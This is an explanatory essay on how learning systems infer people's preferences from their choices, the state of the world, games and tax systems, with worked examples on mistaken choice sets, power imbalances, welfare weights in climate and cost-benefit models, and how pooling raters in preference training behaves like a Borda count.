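A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the choice set, the options the person had or that the learner assumes they had. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan show that this applies to almost every kind of evidence used to teach robots what people want. When a rater compares two answers, the learner knows the choice set because the rater was shown exactly those two. When someone demonstrates a task, the learner has to assume what else they could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to wrong inferences. Mistaken choice sets are therefore a bigger problem when learning from observed behaviour than from raters' comparisons.

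Doing nothing can count as a choice too. In one of their examples, a person watching a robot can switch it off or leave it running. Switching it off is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad, and leaving it on is evidence that the person is content. This inference is reasonable if the person owns the robot. But suppose a warehouse worker sees the firm's robot blocking a fire exit, and the firm fines anyone who stops a robot. If a learner assumes the worker can switch the robot off without penalty, it will mistake the worker's inaction for approval.

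### Five kinds of mistaken choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They sort such mistakes by how the learner's list of options differs from the real list, and by whether the best option on either list, judged by what the person really wants, was open to the person. The table gives their five classes and the average regret each caused in their experiments. Regret is how much worse the robot did, by the person's true reward function, than it would have done with the right list. A negative figure means the wrong list helped.

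| Class | The learner's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The experiments used four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some of the squares. A simulated person had to get from one corner to the opposite one and picked the best route on their own list. From that route, the robot had to infer how the person felt about lava and about time spent walking. The robot was given the value of reaching the goal, which was 2 points. The average regret in class B3 was therefore about as bad as missing the goal.

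That average comes from a few trials with very high regret. The median regret was zero in all five classes, because a wrong list often didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its route. But in the worst of the 24 trials in class B3, regret reached 24.7.

The worst case is when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. In one example, the person could take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible, when the person wanted the opposite.

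A simpler mistake can also do harm. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since that is what "goal" suggests to most people. The robot assumed they had also considered, and rejected, a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This one extra option caused a regret of 0.666.

### Five workers and a dangerous job

Suppose a learner estimates how much workers mind danger. It scores a job as the wage minus k times the danger, counting £200 a week as one point, and assigns equal probability to k being 0.5 or 3. To avoid one unit of danger, a worker would give up £100 a week if k is 0.5 and £600 if k is 3. The only job in town pays £600 a week, or 3 points, and has a danger of 1. Having no job scores −5, because it means hunger and eviction.

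Five workers are offered the job and all five take it. Under the Boltzmann model, with rationality set to 1, the chance that a worker takes it is 99.9% if k is 0.5 and 99.3% if k is 3. Five acceptances shift the odds from even to only 1.03 to 1 in favour of k being 0.5. The learner rightly concludes almost nothing about danger, since nearly anyone would take the job.

Now suppose the learner wrongly assumes that the workers could also have had a safe job paying 2.

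| | Chance of taking the dangerous job if k = 0.5 | If k = 3 | Odds on k = 0.5 after five acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real options: dangerous job or none | 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.03 to 1 |
| Assumed options: dangerous job, safe job or none | 62% | 12% | About 3,900 to 1 |

The learner now puts the probability that workers hardly mind danger close to 1. More data makes this worse, since ten acceptances would raise the odds to about 15 million to 1.

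A firm might use these beliefs to decide whether to buy equipment that removes the danger and costs £200 per worker per week. With the right list of options, the learner estimates that the equipment is worth about £346 per worker, so the firm buys it. Wrongly including an option that workers didn't have lowers the estimate to £100, so the firm doesn't buy it. Workers then lose a great deal if removing the danger is actually worth £600 a week to each of them.

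The learner in this example could even get the preference backwards and infer that workers enjoy danger. Suppose it also considers a third possibility, k = −1, which would mean that they do, and initially treats this as equally likely as k = 0.5. With the wrong list, five acceptances make k = −1 almost six times as likely as k = 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few, because this makes the helpful class A2 more likely and the disastrous class B3 less likely. In the worker's case, this advice works only if k is 0.5. The dangerous job is then the best of the three options, and adding the safe job leads the learner to the truth faster. If k is 3, the safe job would have been best, but the worker never had that option, so adding it puts the learner in class B2.

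Freedman and colleagues also prove that mistakes of classes A1 and A2 cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped. Poverty breaks both conditions. A worker with a large k would choose differently if the safe job existed, and a comfortable person imagining a poor person's options will more often add options than leave them out. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the lists at random is unrealistic, and their averages shouldn't reassure anyone about cases where the error always runs in the same direction.

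The learner could detect the error in its list from the workers' choices. Even if k is 0.5, its model predicts that 38% of workers will take the safe job, so the chance that 20 workers in a row all take the dangerous one is about 1 in 13,000. A learner that gave the real list some probability would soon conclude that the safe job did not exist. But if it also allowed for workers having a strong enough love of danger, it could explain the 20 acceptances without changing its list.

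Refusals are more informative here than acceptances. With the real options, about one worker in 150 turns the job down if k is 3, and about one in 1,800 if k is 0.5. A single refusal therefore multiplies the odds that k is 3 rather than 0.5 by about 12. Records of people at work leave out those who refused the job, so this evidence is easily lost.

A learner that is mistaken about which options people had can also judge the powerful too favourably. If an employer could easily pay more but says that the firm must pay low wages or close, a learner that believes this will miss the evidence of greed in the low wages.

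### When nobody resists

Even with the right list of options, a learner may be unable to tell what an employer wants, because the employer's best action depends on what the workers do. Inverse game theory tries to infer people's aims from how they act towards one another. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests using it to audit pricing software. An auditor would watch how one firm's prices respond to a rival's and infer whether the firm is pursuing profit, pursuing market position or avoiding risk.

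The usual model extends the Boltzmann rule to several people. An action's value is its average payoff, given how often the others take each action available to them. A payoff that depends on an action the others never take doesn't influence behaviour, so a learner can't recover it.

Consider two employers who can offer low pay or fair pay.

| | Workers accept | Workers resist |
|---|---|---|
| First employer, low pay | 2 | 2 |
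| First employer, fair pay | 1 | 1 |
| Second employer, low pay | 2 | −1 |
| Second employer, fair pay | 1 | 1 |

With rationality set to 1, both employers choose low pay 73% of the time when workers always accept. When workers always resist, the first employer still chooses low pay 73% of the time, but the second does so only 12%. In a town where nobody is able to resist, the learner couldn't distinguish the two employers even from a million pay decisions.

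Occasional resistance helps the learner tell the two employers apart, but slowly. If workers resist one time in ten and employers set pay without knowing when, the second employer chooses low pay 67% of the time. The learner then needs about 300 pay decisions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 about which employer it is observing. If workers always resist, three or four decisions are enough.

Power makes it harder to tell strategies from values. The more power an employer has over its workers, the less often they resist, so the record contains less evidence to distinguish a fixed preference for low pay from a habit of paying little when nobody objects. Labour shortages, new unions and changes in the law can provide that evidence by altering what workers do. An employer's negotiations with a powerful bank will also provide some.

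The second employer isn't necessarily kinder. The payoff of −1 might reflect lost production during a strike or a dislike of arguments, rather than concern for the workers. The learner would find out how this employer responds to pressure, which would help predict the employer's behaviour but wouldn't show what the employer cares about.

### When some resistance is still not enough

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that a learner can remain ignorant even when the other side varies its actions. They study a leader who commits to a rule, such as striking in a fixed share of disputes, and a follower who knows the rule and responds to it. The leader wants to infer the follower's payoffs in order to choose a better rule. Lemma 2 shows that if the leader only watches responses to a single rule, then in some games no method can guarantee a nearly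 optimal new rule with a probability above one half, however many responses the leader sees.

A union and an employer can illustrate the proof. The union strikes in half of all disputes, and the employer decides whether to settle before knowing if a strike will follow. One possible employer gives way under pressure. It gets 0.75 for settling when there is a strike or refusing when there isn't, and 0.25 otherwise. Another possible employer is stubborn and has the opposite payoffs. Because strikes come half the time, settling and refusing are both worth 0.5 on average to either employer, so each settles half the time.

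To get settlements, the union should always strike against the employer who gives way, since that employer would then settle 62% of the time at a rationality of 1. It should never strike against the stubborn employer, who would settle only 38% of the time if it did. The past disputes look the same with both employers, so the union can do no better than guess which one it faces.

The proof depends on payoffs that cancel exactly. If the union struck in 60% of disputes, the two employers would settle 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, and a long enough record would tell them apart. The lemma therefore shows that even a large dataset can fail to tell people apart when they all faced the same opponent behaving in the same way, but not that most real bargaining is this hard to interpret. Bergerault and colleagues propose that the leader deliberately vary its behaviour, which a learner with only old records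 can't do.

### When can a learner recover what people want from a game?

A single stable outcome is the hardest evidence to use. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two hunters who can hunt a stag together or catch hares separately. The learner sees both hunt the stag and knows this is a Nash equilibrium, so it can infer only that neither hunter would gain by switching while the other stays. In the original game, a hunter whose partner goes after hares should do the same, but under other payoffs that fit the observation equally well, the hunter should keep hunting the stag.

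Occasional mistakes help the learner, as they did with a single person. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one hunter goes after the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. The learner is given how error-prone each hunter is and the fact that both have the same payoffs. That leaves two equations for two unknowns, so it can work out how much better one action is than the other against each action the partner might take. An employer and a worker don't have the same payoffs, so the learner would have to work out four differences from two percentages.

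Without further assumptions, a learner can recover only the average payoff of each action against what the opponent did. Freihaut and Ramponi show that it can recover the rest, apart from a constant, if the game is zero-sum (one person's gain is the other's loss) and its payoffs are separable. A payoff is separable if it is the sum of a part that depends on one's own action and a part that depends on the opponent's.

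Neither condition suits pay bargaining. A strike costs both sides money, so the game isn't zero-sum. Separability requires low pay to have the same advantage over fair pay whatever the workers do, which is true only of the first employer in the table above. A learner that assumed separability would therefore treat every employer as if resistance made no difference, and would predict that the second employer keeps pay low during a strike.

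Liao and colleagues keep the zero-sum condition but replace separability with the assumption that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as revenue and risk. If one player has m actions and the other n, the players' behaviour gives m + n − 2 equations. The learner can find all the weights if and only if there are as many independent equations as features. With ten actions each, the learner can therefore find the weights of at most 18 features, which determine all 100 payoffs. A short list of features can make the problem solvable, provided it includes what matters to the players.

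This result also assumes that the learner knows how error-prone the players are. Otherwise, it can't tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake, because doubling both the payoffs and the size of the errors leaves behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves that a learner can recover both the payoffs and the players' error rate if it knows the overall scale of the payoffs, the players don't simply choose at random, and there are enough independent equations. If the assumed scale is wrong, the learner can still find how much each feature matters relative to the others. But it can't tell from the game how much the outcome as a whole matters to a player, and a worker may have far more at stake in a wage than an employer does.

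### Kindness, indifference and spite

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) examines how to infer whether people care about each other, in games that needn't be zero-sum. None of the last three results requires the learner to do this. In the paper's model, each person's total reward is their own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others. A λ of 1 means that a person values others' welfare as much as their own, 0 means that they are indifferent to it, and −1 means that they want to harm others as much as they want to benefit themselves.

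In this simplified version of the model, fair pay is worth 2 points more to a worker than low pay. Three employers with different motives could then behave identically.

| Employer | Own gain from low pay | λ | Chooses low pay with this worker | With a worker to whom fair pay is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to workers | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Fairly kind but short of money | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
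| Spiteful | 0 | −0.5 | 73% | 88% |

With the first worker, low pay has a net advantage of 1 point for all three employers. With a second worker, who needs the money more, the fairly kind employer becomes more generous, the spiteful one becomes less generous, and the indifferent one doesn't change.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. A learner that sees each person in two groups can recover everyone's own rewards up to a constant, as long as the groups differ enough in how they respond to what that person does. Not knowing λ in advance adds no ambiguity beyond that constant. In the best case, one extra person and three different groups are enough. In tests on random games and a simulated kitchen with antisocial chefs, their methods accurately recovered both rewards and levels of altruism. A system that failed to separate rewards from altruism, and was then set to act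 altruistically, could work against the people it was meant to help.

The guarantee rests on assumptions that unequal power tends to violate. The games must stay the same when players swap places, so nobody has an advantage from position alone. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that many real interactions, such as market trading and football, meet this condition. But swapping an employer with a worker would change the game, as would swapping the nurse with the landlord who has the only flats near the hospital. The model also gives each person one level of altruism towards everybody, which doesn't fit a manager who is considerate to other managers and harsh to cleaners.

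Judging the strong also depends on having judged the weak correctly. Suppose an employer saves 1 point by leaving out a guard rail, and always chooses the option they rate higher. If the worker counts the danger as a loss of 3 points, the employer's λ must be below one third. If the learner has wrongly concluded that the worker counts it as a loss of only 0.5 points, any λ below 2 fits, which includes an employer who cares about the worker as much as about themselves. The imaginary safe job would therefore make the worker look reckless and the employer look considerate.

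### Whose wants shaped the world?

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) propose that a robot can learn what people want without seeing anyone act. It can learn from the state of the place it arrives in, because people have "already optimized" that place for what they want. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, the people who use the room have presumably been walking round it.

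Their method assumes a single person, Alice, who lived there before the robot arrived. For each reward function Alice might have had, the robot uses the Boltzmann model to add up the probabilities of all the ways she could have brought about the present state. It then compares these reward functions as in ordinary IRL. The robot needs to know how the environment works and which features of it might matter.

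The method worked well in small simulated rooms. A robot told only to go to a door avoided a vase and a toy train in its way. Another, given no instructions, saw two apples in a basket and kept picking apples. A third saw that one of two batteries was gone and that a toy train was still running, so it put the other battery in the train before the train stopped. The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. An intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and so avoided it.

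Most people who share a room want the vase intact, so it matters little whose preferences the robot thinks it is inferring, but it matters much more when people want different things. For example, the owner of a block of 40 flats might control the heating and keep it at 17 degrees when every tenant would prefer 21. A robot that assumes the building's state results from Alice's actions will infer that she likes 17 degrees. It will have mistaken what the owner is willing to spend on heating for what the tenants prefer.

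The method also depends on how much the robot thinks Alice could have done. Shah and colleagues found that the robot got worse at learning to pick apples if it assumed Alice had had much more time than she really did. If she collected only two apples in 100 steps, the robot would infer that she probably didn't want many. Similarly, a robot that sees a leaking ceiling and assumes the tenant has had five years to fix it will conclude that the tenant doesn't mind leaks. But if the lease forbids repairs and the landlord ignores letters, the tenant has in effect had no time at all. As with the worker's imaginary safe job, the robot has credited someone with an option they lacked.

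Shah and colleagues note that a reward function inferred this way will usually favour keeping things as they are, which can conflict with an instruction to change something. For a household robot, that caution is mostly welcome. In the block of flats, it would count against a request to turn the heating up. They also note that people can want things that no human action brought about. People want oxygen in the air, but the robot wouldn't infer this, because nobody put it there. A want that nobody had the power to satisfy would also go undetected.

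One remedy they suggest is to model the environment as the work of several people with different goals, who share some background preferences such as not breaking vases. This would help if the robot knew who controlled what. It could then attribute the 17 degrees to the owner and infer the tenants' wishes from the things they can change. But it would have to be careful about which preferences it counted as shared. It might count the thermostat setting as one because nobody has changed it in years, even though only the owner is satisfied with it.

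People with little power do leave some evidence of what they want. If 30 of the 40 flats contain plug-in heaters, the robot can reasonably infer that the tenants there are cold, especially since heaters are expensive to run. The ten flats without heaters are harder to interpret. Their tenants may be warm enough or unable to afford a heater, and the robot can't tell which from the state of the building.

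## Whose interests count most when many people's behaviour is pooled?

Even if a learner had correctly inferred exactly what the owner of the 40 flats and every tenant want, it would still need a weight for each person's wants before it could set the heating. A welfare weight is the number that multiplies one person's gains when gains are added up across people. Even a simple total uses weights, because it gives every unit the same weight, so the result depends on whether the unit is a pound, a person or a recorded choice.

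### Adding up what people will pay

The workshop that put a £600 Friday delivery ahead of an £80 gearbox repair compared the two in pounds, which favours the rich. Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spending, a common assumption in economics. An extra pound is then worth 1/c to someone who spends c pounds a year. Someone who spends £100,000 a year gets a tenth as much from a pound as someone who spends £10,000, and will pay ten times as much for the same benefit. If a repair brings both customers equal relief and the poorer one offers £80, the richer one will offer £800. A workshop that adds up offers in effect gives the richer customer's relief ten times the weight.

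Economists often evaluate a policy by working out the most each person could pay after the change without ending up worse off than before, then taking the average. According to Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, this average has become the default in studies of industry, trade and health care. Citing other economists, they note that it implicitly gives more weight to people on high incomes, and they argue for looking at the median as well. If a new road is worth £600 to one commuter and its noise costs two neighbours £80 each, the average gain is £147 but the median is a loss of £80.

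The median doesn't require anyone to compare how strongly different people feel, which Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey count as an advantage. It is also a disadvantage, because the median would still be a loss of £80 even if the road saved the commuter's life.

### Inferring weights from who has what

A learner could ignore prices and ask what goal would make the existing distribution of income the best possible one. Suppose a landlord spends £90,000 a year and a tenant £10,000, and the learner assumes that a planner divided the £100,000 between them to maximise

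w₁ log c₁ + w₂ log c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the landlord's and the tenant's spending, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. At the best division, moving a pound from one person to the other can't increase the total. The last pound must therefore have the same weighted value for both, which means that w₁/c₁ = w₂/c₂. Each person's share of the money then equals their weight, so the learner infers weights of 0.9 for the landlord and 0.1 for the tenant.

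Suppose a system with these weights has to divide another £10,000. The best division of the £110,000 total gives the landlord £99,000 and the tenant £11,000, so £9,000 of the new money goes to the landlord. A system with equal weights that could hand out only the new money would give all of it to the tenant.

The inferred weights depend heavily on how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If an extra pound is worth 1/c² instead of 1/c, the condition becomes w₁/c₁² = w₂/c₂², and the landlord's weight is 81 times the tenant's. The system would still divide new money 90:10, because the larger weight offsets the faster fall in the value of a pound. If a pound were worth the same to everyone, the 90:10 split would be consistent with equal weights. It is impossible to tell from the split alone which assumption is right. The effect is also perverse, because assuming that a poor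 person needs an extra pound more lowers the weight inferred for that person.

The inference works only if the outcome was somebody's best choice, but perhaps nobody planned the split and the landlord inherited the flats. The robot that attributed every feature of a building to Alice made a similar assumption.

### Climate models that keep the world's incomes as they are

Some climate economists use weights of this kind on purpose, in models that combine the economy and the climate to estimate, among other things, the best price for carbon emissions. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains that the optimal policy in a model with several regions and equal weights is to move income from rich regions to poor ones until everyone has the same. Many modellers saw this as a nuisance. Stanton quotes one team as writing that without special weights the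 far larger problem of underdevelopment would drown out climate change.

Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, remove the recommendation to move money to the poor. The modeller first runs the model without transfers between regions and calculates how much an extra dollar is worth in each. The modeller then sets each region's weight to one divided by that value and runs the model again. An extra dollar now counts the same everywhere, so transfers to the poor bring no benefit in the model. Under the logarithmic assumption, the weights match each region's share of total consumption per head, just as the landlord's weight matched the landlord's share. The modeller Alan Manne described Negishi weights as each region's "dollar voting rights".

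Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, measured how much these weights matter in RICE, a well-known model that divides the world into 12 regions. In 2025 a person in the United States received about 70 times as much weight as a person in Africa. RICE assumes that the value of a dollar falls somewhat faster as consumption rises than in the logarithmic case, so this ratio corresponds to Americans consuming about 17 times as much per head as Africans. The table compares three policies, with carbon prices in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

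| Weights and policy | Best carbon price in 2025 | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 everywhere | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one price for the world | $29 everywhere | 2.93°C |
| Equal weights, prices free to differ | From $5 in Africa to $338 in the United States | 2.60°C |

Equal weights raise the single world price by about 15%, mainly because of Africa. The model projects that climate change will do disproportionate damage there, and Africa's population is growing fastest. If Africa alone chose the world price, it would pick $64, compared with $30 for the United States. When Lang gave Africa a weight of zero and counted everyone else equally, the best price was almost the same as under Negishi weights.

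Equal weights make a bigger difference when prices can vary by region. Rich regions then cut their emissions much more and the poorest three emit more than before, but total emissions over the model's whole period are 21% lower than under Negishi weights.

These numbers come from one model, and equal weights don't always lead to stricter policy. Lang proves that, in a world of two regions, equal weights raise a single carbon price only if the poorer region would prefer a higher price than the richer one. A single price also depends more on how the model treats future generations than on regional weights. When Lang reduced the rate at which the model discounts future wellbeing from 1.5% to 0.1% a year, the price under Negishi weights rose from $25 to about $100.

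Defenders of Negishi weights say that the weights only simulate what markets would do and imply no judgement about whose welfare matters. They also point out that large transfers between countries are politically unrealistic. Lang replies that whether transfers are possible is a separate question from whether they are desirable. The equal-weight policies in the table also rule out transfers, but they do so through an explicit constraint rather than by changing the weights. Stanton adds that the models are inconsistent because they assume that a dollar matters less to richer future generations but not to richer regions today.

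### Inferring weights from taxes

Taxes are probably a better guide to a society's values than the distribution of income, because governments deliberately choose them. Economists use the inverse-optimum method to work out which welfare weights would make a country's existing taxes the best available. This method is the economic counterpart of IRL. The tax system is the observed behaviour, the weights are the unknown reward function, and the behavioural model is the assumption that the government chose the taxes that best served those weights. The economist must also know how people respond to taxes, just as an IRL learner must know which outcomes follow from which actions.

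The calculation is simplest for the highest earners. A higher top rate takes more from each pound they earn, but it also leads them to earn or report less. If a government stops raising the rate while it could still collect more, the method concludes that it cares to some extent about what top earners lose. Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, give the weight on top earners as

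g = 1 − a × e × τ / (1 − τ)

where τ is the top tax rate. The number e measures how strongly taxable income responds when people keep more of each extra pound, and a is larger when very high incomes are rarer. A weight of 1 means that the government values a pound in a top earner's pocket as much as a pound of public money. A weight of 0 means that it cares only about the revenue.

With a = 3 and e = 0.2, which are realistic figures for Sweden, a top rate of 50% implies a weight of 0.4. A rate of 70% implies −0.4, as if the government were giving up revenue to make the rich poorer. But if e is only 0.1, the same 70% rate implies a weight of +0.3. Whether a government seems hostile to the rich can therefore depend on the value of e, which economists still argue about, and on what politicians believed it to be.

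Researchers have applied the method to several countries, with conflicting results. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) used the detailed tax plans that four parties submitted to the official forecasting agency before the 2002 election. Bastani and Lundberg covered Swedish taxes from 1971 to 2012. For the United States, *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) covered 1979 to 2010, and *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) used all income tax returns from 2012. *The Welfare of Nations* (Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues, 2024) compared France with the United States between 1995 and 2007. Where the table gives a number, an average person has a weight of about 1.

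| Study | Low incomes | Middle incomes | High incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, Netherlands | Below the middle | Highest | About zero or slightly negative |
| Bastani and Lundberg, Sweden | High for people out of work, low for low earners | Highest among workers in most years | Negative |
| Lockwood and Weinzierl, US after 1986 | Nearly the same as the middle | Nearly the same as low incomes | Above 0.6 for the top 1% |
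| Hendren, US | About 1.15 | In between | About 0.65 |
| Le Grand and colleagues, France | Highest | Lower | Rising again |
| Le Grand and colleagues, US | Lowest | In between | Highest |

In both the Netherlands and Sweden, the method suggests that governments or parties gave most weight, at least among workers, to people with middle incomes. This is evidence against the view that public decisions always favour the rich. The negative weights at the top are less certain. If high earners respond less to taxes than assumed, those weights are no longer negative in the Dutch study or in the later Swedish years. The Dutch preference for middle incomes over low ones remains even then.

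The American results conflict. Weights fall with income in two of the studies and mostly rise with it in the third. Le Grand and colleagues, whose paper is a preliminary draft, include taxes on capital and consumption as well as public debt, and model how people build up wealth. Many different sets of weights would fit those policies equally well, which is the same identifiability problem that affects IRL. They select the set closest to equal weights, and another rule could give a different answer.

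### Does a tax system show what a society values?

Even a correctly inferred weight may reflect a strategy. Jacobs and colleagues call their results "political weights" because a party's tax plan also serves to win votes and prepare for coalition talks. Despite heated campaign rhetoric, the four parties' plans barely departed from the existing system. By one measure of how the weights vary across incomes, the Labour Party and the conservative-liberals changed them by 2–3%, and even the Socialist Party by only 14%.

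The researchers suggest that parties compete for the many middle-income voters and don't want to alienate future coalition partners, and that organised interests block reform. A party that cares most about the poor but needs middle-income votes could therefore publish the same tax plan as a party that cares most about people on middle incomes, even though their values differ.

Lockwood and Weinzierl face a similar puzzle about the American rich. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar for someone in the top 1% should count for about 4% as much as a dollar for a typical family. But the weights they infer for the top 1% are more than 0.6, against an average of 1. Either Americans value the gains of the rich much more than economists usually assume, or they believe that taxes do unusually large damage to the economy, or the political system doesn't carry out what they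 want.

Surveys offer some support for the last explanation. A substantial majority of Americans say high earners should pay more tax, and only a minority think the concerns of average citizens influence officials. However, the answers may depend on what people are told before they answer, and Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that existing data can't settle the matter.

The tax reform of 1986 adds to the doubt. It cut the top rate on earnings from 50% to 28%, and the inferred weight on high earners rose sharply. The public may have become more sympathetic to the rich within a few years, but possibly only the tax law changed.

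Hendren avoids the question by reading the weights as costs. On this reading, a weight of 1.15 means that making a low earner $1 better off through the tax system costs the American government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get a larger tax credit. Making a high earner $1 better off costs only about $0.65, because lower tax rates encourage high earners to earn more, and they pay tax on the extra income.

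These costs bear on an old argument for counting every dollar equally. In 1939 and 1940 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers. If compensation were free, adding up everyone's gains and losses in money would be enough. But compensation through taxes changes how much people work. Suppose a policy gives poor people $1 and costs rich people $1.50. It fails if we simply add up the gains and losses, but it passes with Hendren's weights, since 1.15 × $1 is more than 0.65 × $1.50. Giving the poor that dollar through taxes instead would cost the rich about $1.77.

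On the same basis, the growth in American household incomes from 1979 to 2012 was worth about $15,000 per household, compared with $18,000 on a simple average, because so much of it went to the rich.

None of this shows whether the poor deserve more. The weights would be the same in a country where nobody cared about inequality, as long as incomes, taxes and people's responses to taxes were the same. A system that took 1.15 and 0.65 as a society's values would confuse the cost of redistribution with the society's opinion of it.

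### The American attempt to set weights openly

A government can also choose weights explicitly. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies assess the costs and benefits of regulations, revised its main guidance on the subject, Circular A-4. The new version allowed agencies to multiply each income group's gains and losses by

(the group's median income ÷ the national median income)^−1.4

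A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.6, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.38, so a dollar for the poorer group counts as much as about seven dollars for the richer one. The office published a draft in April 2023 and the final version that November, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025 (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). A similar document on federal spending, Circular A-94, was still in force when Robinson wrote in May 2025.

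Many specialists in cost-benefit analysis opposed the weights. One objection was that the weights reflected the values of a particular administration, not those of American society. The formula assumes that society wants to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and that the same income brings everyone the same wellbeing. Voters had never agreed to either assumption. Opponents also complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce the figure of 1.4. If it were 1.0, a dollar for the poorer group would count as four dollars for the richer one instead of seven.

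Another objection was that the weights would waste money. Suppose a flood threatens to destroy a $40,000 house owned by a family on half the median income. With a weight of 2.6, saving the house counts as a benefit of about $106,000, so a $90,000 flood wall passes a cost-benefit test. The family would rather have $60,000 in cash, which would also be cheaper for whoever pays for the wall. This is a good argument for using cash where possible, but an agency that writes flood rules usually can't hand out money, and if the alternative is no wall and no cash, the family loses the house.

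American agencies already valued preventing a death equally at every income level, although richer people would pay more to reduce their own risk. Under the final circular, agencies were therefore not supposed to apply income weights to these values. The reasoning was that people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the value of an extra dollar falls, so using one value for everyone already had the effect of weighting by income. Opponents replied that the evidence didn't support such an exact match.

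Going back to unweighted sums would still mean choosing weights, because it gives every dollar a weight of 1 whoever receives it. Hendren's costs would justify a much smaller adjustment than the circular's. They make a dollar for the poorest count about 1.8 times as much as a dollar for the richest, while the circular's formula gives a ratio of seven between two groups whose incomes are much closer together.

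### When each comparison counts once

When a language model learns from raters' choices between two answers, a millionaire's choice has the same effect on the reward model as the choice of someone with £10 in the bank. The rich gain an advantage only if they, or people who share their views, make more of the comparisons. But an ordinary comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater.

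Suppose a council's chatbot can put one piece of advice at the top of its replies, either about savings accounts or about help with the rent. Ten users compare the two. For simplicity, assume each person values one point of benefit at 0.1% of their income, which is £60 for someone on £60,000 and £10 for someone on £10,000.

| | Case 1: eight users on £60,000 each gain 1 point from savings advice, two on £10,000 each gain 10 points from rent advice | Case 2: two users on £60,000 each gain 1 point from savings advice, eight on £10,000 each gain 1 point from rent advice |
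|---|---|---|
| Adding up what users would pay | Savings, £480 to £200 | Savings, £120 to £80 |
| Counting comparisons | Savings, 8 to 2 | Rent, 8 to 2 |
| Adding up benefits equally | Rent, 20 to 8 | Rent, 8 to 2 |

Counting comparisons protects the poor when they are the majority, but not when they are a minority with a lot at stake. In the second case, it protects eight poor users whom two well-off users would outweigh if payments were added up. Pooling therefore favours the powerful in systems that learn from spending or from the existing distribution of income. This is much less true of systems that learn from comparisons, which favour whichever group has the most raters.

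Strong preferences make people's choices more consistent, but only up to a point. Under the usual formula, a user with 1 point at stake picks the better answer 73% of the time and a user with 10 points at stake almost always does, so a stake ten times as large raises the rate by only about 27 percentage points. In the first case, savings advice would still win about 58% of all comparisons, and the reward model would score it higher.

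Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a similar case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly and badly harms the few who can't afford college without the grant.

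They also find that this kind of training follows a voting rule called the Borda count when a reward model pools people whose differences are not among its inputs. Under this rule, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, an answer that wins more comparisons overall therefore gets a higher score.

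The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to a tenant who is late with the rent: an offer of instalments, a reminder and a threat. Sixty raters like the offer best, then the reminder, then the threat. The other forty like the reminder best, then the threat, then the offer. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the offer gets 120 points, the reminder 140 and the threat 40. The reminder wins, although 60 raters prefer the offer. Without the threat on the list, the offer would beat the reminder by 60 to 40.

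The threat cannot win, because every rater prefers the reminder to it, but including it changes which reply wins. Whoever chooses the answers that raters see can therefore influence what the model learns without changing any rater's preferences. A developer has this power even if its raters are perfectly representative.

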